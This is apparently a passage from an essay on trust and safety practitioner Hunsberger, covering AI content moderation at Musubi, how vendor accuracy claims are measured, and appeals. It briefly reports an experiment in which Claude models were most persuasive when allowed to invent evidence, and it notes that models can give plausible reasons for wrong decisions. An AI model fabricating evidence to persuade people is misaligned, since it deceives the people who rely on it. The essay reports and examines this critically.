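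As Hunsberger had argued at Grindr, good trust and safety work goes unnoticed. Nobody can list the lawsuits it has prevented, so advocates often turn to commercial arguments. The workshop's description called trust and safety an investment that drives user growth and brand reputation. Hunsberger and Integrity Institute co-founder Jeff Allen also discussed the business case for safer platforms in *The Future of Trust & Safety*, an Institute episode recorded after Meta changed its policies. The business case may persuade executives, but relying on it is risky. If a company loosens its rules and loses no customers, the argument no longer holds, even if some users are worse off.

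Advocacy can also harm the advocate, as Hunsberger found while seeking promotion at Grindr. She said expectations of professional behaviour are especially unhelpful to women, queer people and people of colour. She believes people trust her because she is bad at hiding what she thinks. She has to be more guarded with chief executives, board members and regulators, which she said takes away some of what makes her herself.

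She has been freer to speak than many of her readers. By the time the newsletter began, she worked for a supplier rather than a platform, so she did not have to defend a platform's decisions. Her employers also had a commercial interest in her reputation because trust and safety teams were potential customers.

### The dispute with Platformer

In July 2025 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, returned from TrustCon and criticised the profession's leaders for staying silent after large platforms reversed policies on hate speech and misinformation. As far as Newton could tell, no leader in the field had resigned in protest and talked about it publicly. He also thought the field had moved from human rights towards mere compliance with regulation. He argued that the silence looked like surrender to outsiders, whatever the reasons for it.

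Hunsberger replied on LinkedIn that the column seemed "unnecessarily adversarial". She said such coverage was why people in her field often felt unsafe talking to the press, because it portrayed them as failures even when they were doing so much. Newton quoted her, along with many other readers, in his next edition. He answered that he didn't consider any of them failures and that content moderators had been his heroes since he began writing about them often in 2019. But he said he had wanted leaders to consider the consequences of staying silent, even if they had very good reasons.

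Several readers gave such reasons. Some said that executives had made the decisions and that Newton was blaming their subordinates. Workers feared that they would be fired and that no one else would hire them, because the industry was shrinking and the largest platforms had adopted similar policies. Others doubted that protest would change anything, or feared being harassed as Yoel Roth was after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety. One defended compliance because European regulation at least set a minimum standard, whereas idealism had not worked. Newton also had supporters. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, said that companies now often asked only how little they could do and still avoid fines.

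Hunsberger's comment, as Newton quoted it, was about his tone and did not dispute his main claim. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued in another reply that the work can succeed only behind the scenes, and that it is a mistake to expect practitioners to serve mainly as public advocates. Hunsberger wants practitioners to speak publicly, but the two positions are compatible if they explain in general how such decisions are made and argue about particular ones in private. Newton, however, was asking for public opposition to particular decisions, which general explanations don't provide.

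Hunsberger had criticised the rollbacks a few days before Newton's column, in her conversation with Navaroli. Jerrel Peterson, Spotify's director of content policy, said it was hard to watch companies withdraw policies with less rigour than had gone into writing them. Hunsberger said she had seen and heard of the same pattern, and that this was the part that hurt most. She said companies that adopted hateful policies should at least measure the impact and "own up to it".

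User reports alone would be a poor measure of the rule change's effects. Once a platform allows an insult, people have less reason to report it, so reports may fall even if insults become more common. It would be better to judge random samples of posts from before and after the change by the old rule. The company could also check whether the people that rule had protected were posting less or leaving. If it changed the rule in a few countries first, it could compare them with the rest.

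Hunsberger is a partial exception to Newton's charge. She publicly condemned the rollbacks under her own name, but she worked for a supplier and was not resigning from a platform that had made them.

In Safe Space's *TrustCon Roundtable*, recorded a year later in 2026, Whitelaw, Roth and the child safety adviser Vaishnavi J discussed how people in the field could tell its story more effectively. By then, Roth ran trust and safety at Match Group.

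## AI moderation at Musubi and views on generative AI

Musubi's founders came largely from Hunsberger's earlier employers. Tom Quisel, the chief executive, had been chief technical officer at OkCupid and Grindr, and Christian Rudder had co-founded OkCupid. They started the company in 2023 with Filip Jankovic, now its chief AI officer. Musubi (2025) announced $5 million in seed funding in February 2025. Google's *Gemini AI empowers Musubi to build a new era of online trust*, a promotional case study of a company that uses Google's AI models, gives the total raised as $8 million.

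Grindr was already a Musubi customer when the company raised its seed funding, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musubi, AI content moderation startup, raises $5 million in seed funding*. If it still is, Hunsberger is working for a supplier to her former employer for the second time. Another customer, the social network Bluesky, had grown past 20 million users after the 2024 American election, and its moderators could not keep up with the reports. Bluesky's head of trust and safety praised how quickly Musubi detected fake and scam accounts.

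Hunsberger told All Tech Is Human that she acts as a "translator" at Musubi, bringing the needs of trust and safety teams and users into product design. She also writes prompts, the instructions given to a language model, and creates teaching material for practitioners. Musubi makes money when platforms use AI for moderation, so she has a commercial interest in what she says about AI moderation.

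In April 2024, as a guest host on Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she had explained why product designers need such a person. X had just begun displaying links to its old Twitter address as links to X. The change also affected any other address that ended in the same letters, so a scammer could register one that would appear as Netflix's. Hunsberger said somebody who had spent years fighting scammers should have been in the room.

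### How a language model applies a policy

ECNL (2025), a European legal nonprofit, defines generative AI as systems that create new content resembling their training data. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, and when they are used for moderation, the content they create is a decision about a user's post.

The process starts with a written rule. The invented dating app that banned phone numbers, for example, would now prohibit directing readers to another messaging service but exempt helplines. A policy specialist puts this rule into a prompt, along with its purpose, some examples and the list of answers the model may give. The software then sends the prompt and a user's profile to the model. Musubi's product for this, PolicyAI, uses Google's Gemini models, which return a label, a severity score and the reasoning. For a profile that includes "same name on the yellow app",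 the model might return the label "off-platform contact", a moderate severity score, and the reasoning that the phrase refers to a messaging service.

Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, advised that a model follows a policy much more faithfully when the prompt is well formatted, sensibly ordered and carefully specifies its categories. Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had run a team at Facebook working on elections and civic life. If the categories "scam" and "off-platform contact" overlap, for example, the model has no good basis for choosing between them, and two users who wrote the same thing could get different penalties.

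The platform also decides what happens after the model returns a result. It might remove clear and serious violations automatically, leave clearly acceptable profiles alone, and send the rest to a moderator. This is a human-in-the-loop design, in which people decide or check some cases. But a flagged item doesn't always go to a person. In the arrangement Quisel described to NBC Bay Area, PolicyAI passes flagged posts to a second system, AIMod, which simulates the decision a human moderator would make.

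To test whether this works, the specialist needs a "golden set" of items that people have labelled with particular care. Suppose the dating app has 500 such profiles and the model disagrees with the labels on 40. The specialist might find that the model misinterpreted the prompt in 15 cases and that the people labelled 10 incorrectly. The policy might not cover the other 15, perhaps because the profile links to the user's art portfolio. The specialist then rewrites the rule or the prompt and runs the test again. After several rounds, the prompt will be tuned to those 500 profiles, so the final test should use profiles that weren't used in the revisions.

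Musubi has automated part of this work. In Product Talk's *Beyond Black Box Scores*, its staff described a "policy optimizer" that helps customers revise their instructions without a data scientist. They also use an AI model as a judge when the AI and a human moderator disagree. This saves a lot of reading, but the judge may make the same errors as the first model, so a person still has to check a sample of its decisions.

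Hunsberger complained that outsourced moderation teams followed the letter of a policy and missed its spirit. A prompt can state the purpose of a rule, and the model will take it into account on every item, whereas productivity targets can discourage human moderators from doing so. If the prompt doesn't mention helplines, though, the model may remove them all. A human moderator who noticed the problem could tell a team leader, but a model will report it only if the system is designed to flag such problems.

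### The difference from a classifier

A classifier learns only from labelled examples, not from the written rule. If the platform decides to exempt helplines, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. Axios' *Grindr partners with Spectrum Labs on AI moderation* (2022) reported that the Spectrum Labs system Grindr adopted that year needed weeks or more of adjustment for each customer. Musubi says its customers can update a policy in minutes, but that is the time it takes to edit the text, and checking the effects should take longer.

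A language model can also give a reason for each decision, while a classifier usually gives only a score. These reasons are useful for finding gaps in a policy. They are weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision, because the model generates them like any other text and can produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

Classifiers are still much cheaper and faster than language models. Musubi's clients handle hundreds of millions of actions a month, according to Product Talk. If a language model cost a tenth of a cent per item, checking 200 million items would cost $200,000 a month. Musubi therefore combines language models with older kinds of machine learning, and Google says one part of Musubi's system learns continuously from moderators' decisions.

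A model trained on moderators' decisions can correct their occasional mistakes, but not the mistakes their rules require. This limits Musubi's sales pitch. Quisel told NBC Bay Area that moderators inevitably make mistakes and that this creates an opportunity for AI. If one tired moderator in twenty approves an obvious scam, a model trained on all their decisions will probably learn to reject it. But if every moderator removes helplines because the rule requires it, the model will learn to do the same.

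### What "90%+ precision" means

Google's case study includes the claim that Musubi moderates content with "90%+ precision". Precision is the share of flagged items that truly break the rules. At exactly 90 per cent, a system that flags 100,000 items flags 10,000 of them wrongly. If the platform removes flagged items automatically, users are left to appeal those mistakes. The figure also doesn't show how many violations the system missed, which recall measures.

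The results that Google goes on to report are not precision figures at all. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). Musubi reports scores of 90 to 95 per cent in three recent pilots and as high as 98 per cent in some cases. An F1 score does penalise missed violations, so in that respect it is a better measure than the headline's. But very different systems can have the same score. Each of these three invented systems flags 100,000 items and has an F1 score of 90 per cent:

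| Precision | Recall | Wrongly flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82.5% | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 82% | 99.7% | 18,000 | About 200 |

A platform looking for child abuse images would probably prefer the system in the bottom row and have people check what it flags. A platform that automatically deletes clumsy flirting should prefer the one in the top row.

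The results also depend on which items the company tested. A system that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable profiles would have a precision of 90 per cent on a test set that is half violations. On a live service where one profile in a hundred breaks the rules, the same system would produce 9,000 correct flags and 99,000 wrong ones per million profiles, a precision of about 8 per cent. Google does not say how common violations were in Musubi's pilots.

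Musubi has also claimed an error rate ten times lower than a human moderator's. NBC Bay Area attributes this claim to the company and gives neither rate. Overall error rates are also easy to misread. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, a system that approves everything misses every violation but has an error rate of only 1 per cent.

Independent researchers could test such claims if platforms gave them the data. Hunsberger wanted this well before she joined Musubi. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech in 2024, she discussed research by the journalist Mark Scott, in which trust and safety executives said they wanted to work with outside researchers but were stopped by their companies' lawyers. She thought the lawyers' worries about liability were valid, but that it was "not good" to keep apart people who were all trying to make the internet safer. The same argument applies to suppliers of AI moderation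 and their customers.

### Persuasion and labels

In the same episode, Hunsberger said that every trust and safety leader she talked to was preoccupied with AI, both as a tool for moderation and as a way of producing more harmful content. She had chosen to discuss an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked people to read arguments written by humans and by its Claude models, then report how much each one had changed their minds. The researchers tried four approaches with the models, and the most persuasive approach was the one that let the models make up evidence.

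Hunsberger concluded that people accept confident claims without checking them. The experiment only partly supports this, because it measured whether readers agreed with an argument, not whether they would have checked the facts if the matter had been important to them. Her more specific worry was that checking might not help. Someone could invent a fact and set up several bogus news sites to repeat it. A person who searched for the fact would then find an AI-generated summary at the top of the results that confirmed it and cited the bogus sites.

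Whitelaw asked whether publishing the research had given bad actors a guide. Hunsberger agreed that it had, but thought they were probably already testing arguments on real people, so defenders needed to understand the methods too. She favoured citations, labels and campaigns to teach scepticism, even on platforms that don't carry news. Above all, she wanted schools to teach children how to research a claim.

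Meta had just announced that it would label more AI-generated images, video and audio. Hunsberger called this "a step in the right direction". Frequent labels might make people more sceptical in general, but people who came to rely on them might trust a fake more because it had no label, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. She also expected platforms to catch fakes of politicians more reliably than fakes of private people. Almost everyone on a dating app is a private person, so platforms would be more likely to miss the fakes that users there most need labelled.

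Hunsberger said platforms had been making rules about manipulated media since long before generative AI. She said they should consider the harm an image might do as well as whether it was real. She did not want them to remove every altered image, and thought satire and harmless jokes could stay.

### User reports and appeals

A June 2025 edition of Hunsberger's newsletter, *Can LLMs fix the flaws in user reporting?*, discussed a more hopeful use of language models, helping with both reports and appeals.

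User reports have obvious flaws. Hunsberger had found that people on Grindr reported a message from one sender but welcomed practically the same message from another. Users also have to fit what happened to them into categories that somebody else wrote. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes this harder because it requires reports of illegal content to be properly substantiated. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* that users must therefore turn their complaints into legal categories and reasons. They studied whether language models could help users do this.

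A model could ask a few questions instead of presenting a menu. Someone who selects "harassment" because a stranger keeps making new accounts to contact them could explain this in their own words, and the model could ask for the account names and pass on a usable summary. Someone who just found a message unappealing might learn that blocking the sender would solve the problem. But the model would also help people who make false reports. Moderators can often spot malicious reports because they are vague or badly argued, and the model would fix those flaws.

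In appeals, a model could explain a rule to a user who has misunderstood it, at any hour and in many languages. At Grindr, Hunsberger thought such misunderstandings caused a lot of appeals. Letting a model decide appeals is riskier. Grindr's procedure relied on a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, and running the same model again with the same prompt would not provide that independence. The model might also give a convincing explanation for a wrong decision. The Anthropic experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since confident, invented evidence persuaded people best.

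In 2022, Hunsberger promised that a person would review any appeal against an automated decision. That review is a better safeguard, as long as the reviewer looks at the evidence before reading the model's reasons.

### Jobs and the hardest cases

Hunsberger wrote about trust and safety jobs in another 2025 edition, *The new(ish) job roles in T&S*. Her own work at Musubi is an example of how people who once would have told moderators how to apply a rule now also write it for an AI system. She told All Tech Is Human that trust and safety teams manage the systems that moderate users and set limits for new generative AI products. She advised newcomers to be curious about technological change and to look for roles where they could experiment and build.

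She wants people to concentrate on the most difficult and serious cases, and to fix the causes of problems instead of "moderating one-by-one". PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) also says that automation is reducing routine moderation and making complex work more important. Most moderators could still lose their jobs. If AI took over 80 per cent of the cases from a team of 100, and the remaining cases took twice as long as the previous average, the platform would need 40 people.

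TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators and replace them with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. RMIT's *The Repost* reported in July 2026 that many of the people who had helped train the AI models, often suffering for it, looked likely to lose their work to those models. The new jobs may be fewer, in another country, and with a different employer, so a moderator in Honduras or the Philippines can't count on getting one. Hunsberger had wanted outsourcing firms to teach moderators other skills so that they could leave. Automation makes this training more urgent, but a firm that is losing contracts has less money for it.

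Moderators' health is a good argument for automation, since nobody should have to look at images of child abuse if software can recognise them. But the moderators who remain may have a worse day than before, because a queue of only the hardest cases lacks the routine ones that give them some relief. The PartnerHero guide that Hunsberger wrote recommended much less productive time for people who review the worst material. If platforms adopted the same limit for these smaller teams, they would save less money than the number of automated decisions suggests.

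The system must also identify the hard cases before it can send them to people. A model can pass on a message when it has low confidence about whether "generous" refers to money. If it makes a mistake with high confidence, no moderator will see it unless the platform also checks a random sample of high-confidence decisions. Other cases are hard because experienced moderators disagree about them. A golden set gives each of these a single correct answer, so a model can score well by matching whichever moderator wrote the label. It would be more honest to record the disagreement, and to give the affected user a reason and a chance to reply.

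### Trust and safety and responsible AI

Most broadly, Hunsberger argues that trust and safety and responsible AI "must be one and the same". She told All Tech Is Human that companies had historically separated them. Trust and safety teams enforced rules against people who behaved badly, while responsible AI teams worked to make the technology fair and transparent. She thinks the separation no longer makes sense when AI both moderates users and creates some of the harm.

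When Hunsberger returned to Ctrl-Alt-Speech in 2025, the topics listed by The Future of Free Speech included people with body dysmorphia who had asked AI to rate their looks, and misinformation from X's chatbot, Grok. The main problem in these cases isn't a user breaking a rule, so a team that only polices users would have little role in addressing them.

The argument also applies to moderation tools. In June 2025, a panel of civil society groups and an industry partnership discussed how using language models for moderation affects freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* reports that the speakers based their analysis on documented harms and were also concerned about the concentration of power.

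Musubi partly addresses concerns about expression by letting each customer write its own policy, so a queer dating app need not accept a general supplier's idea of what is too sexual. This would have addressed one of Grindr's worries in 2022. But the customer controls only the instructions, not the model. If many platforms use Gemini and it misreads a minority's slang, they may all make the same mistake, and users won't escape it by moving between them. A platform can correct its prompt once it knows about the problem. To find out, it would have to compare error rates between groups of users, which requires the kind of personal data that Hunsberger said Grindr did not want to hold.

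Privacy is harder to protect through a prompt because PolicyAI sends users' content to an outside model. On Grindr, that content could reveal a person's sexuality. NBC Bay Area did not report which of Musubi's products Grindr uses, so this may not happen there. A platform that sends out such content would need to know what data the model's supplier keeps, for how long, and which governments could demand it.

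A combined team would at least have to consider these questions before buying the software. The risk is that the same managers would have to both cut moderation costs and judge whether the cheaper system was fair. The two fields could share their knowledge, as Hunsberger wants, while someone outside the team kept the power to audit its systems and publish the error rates.
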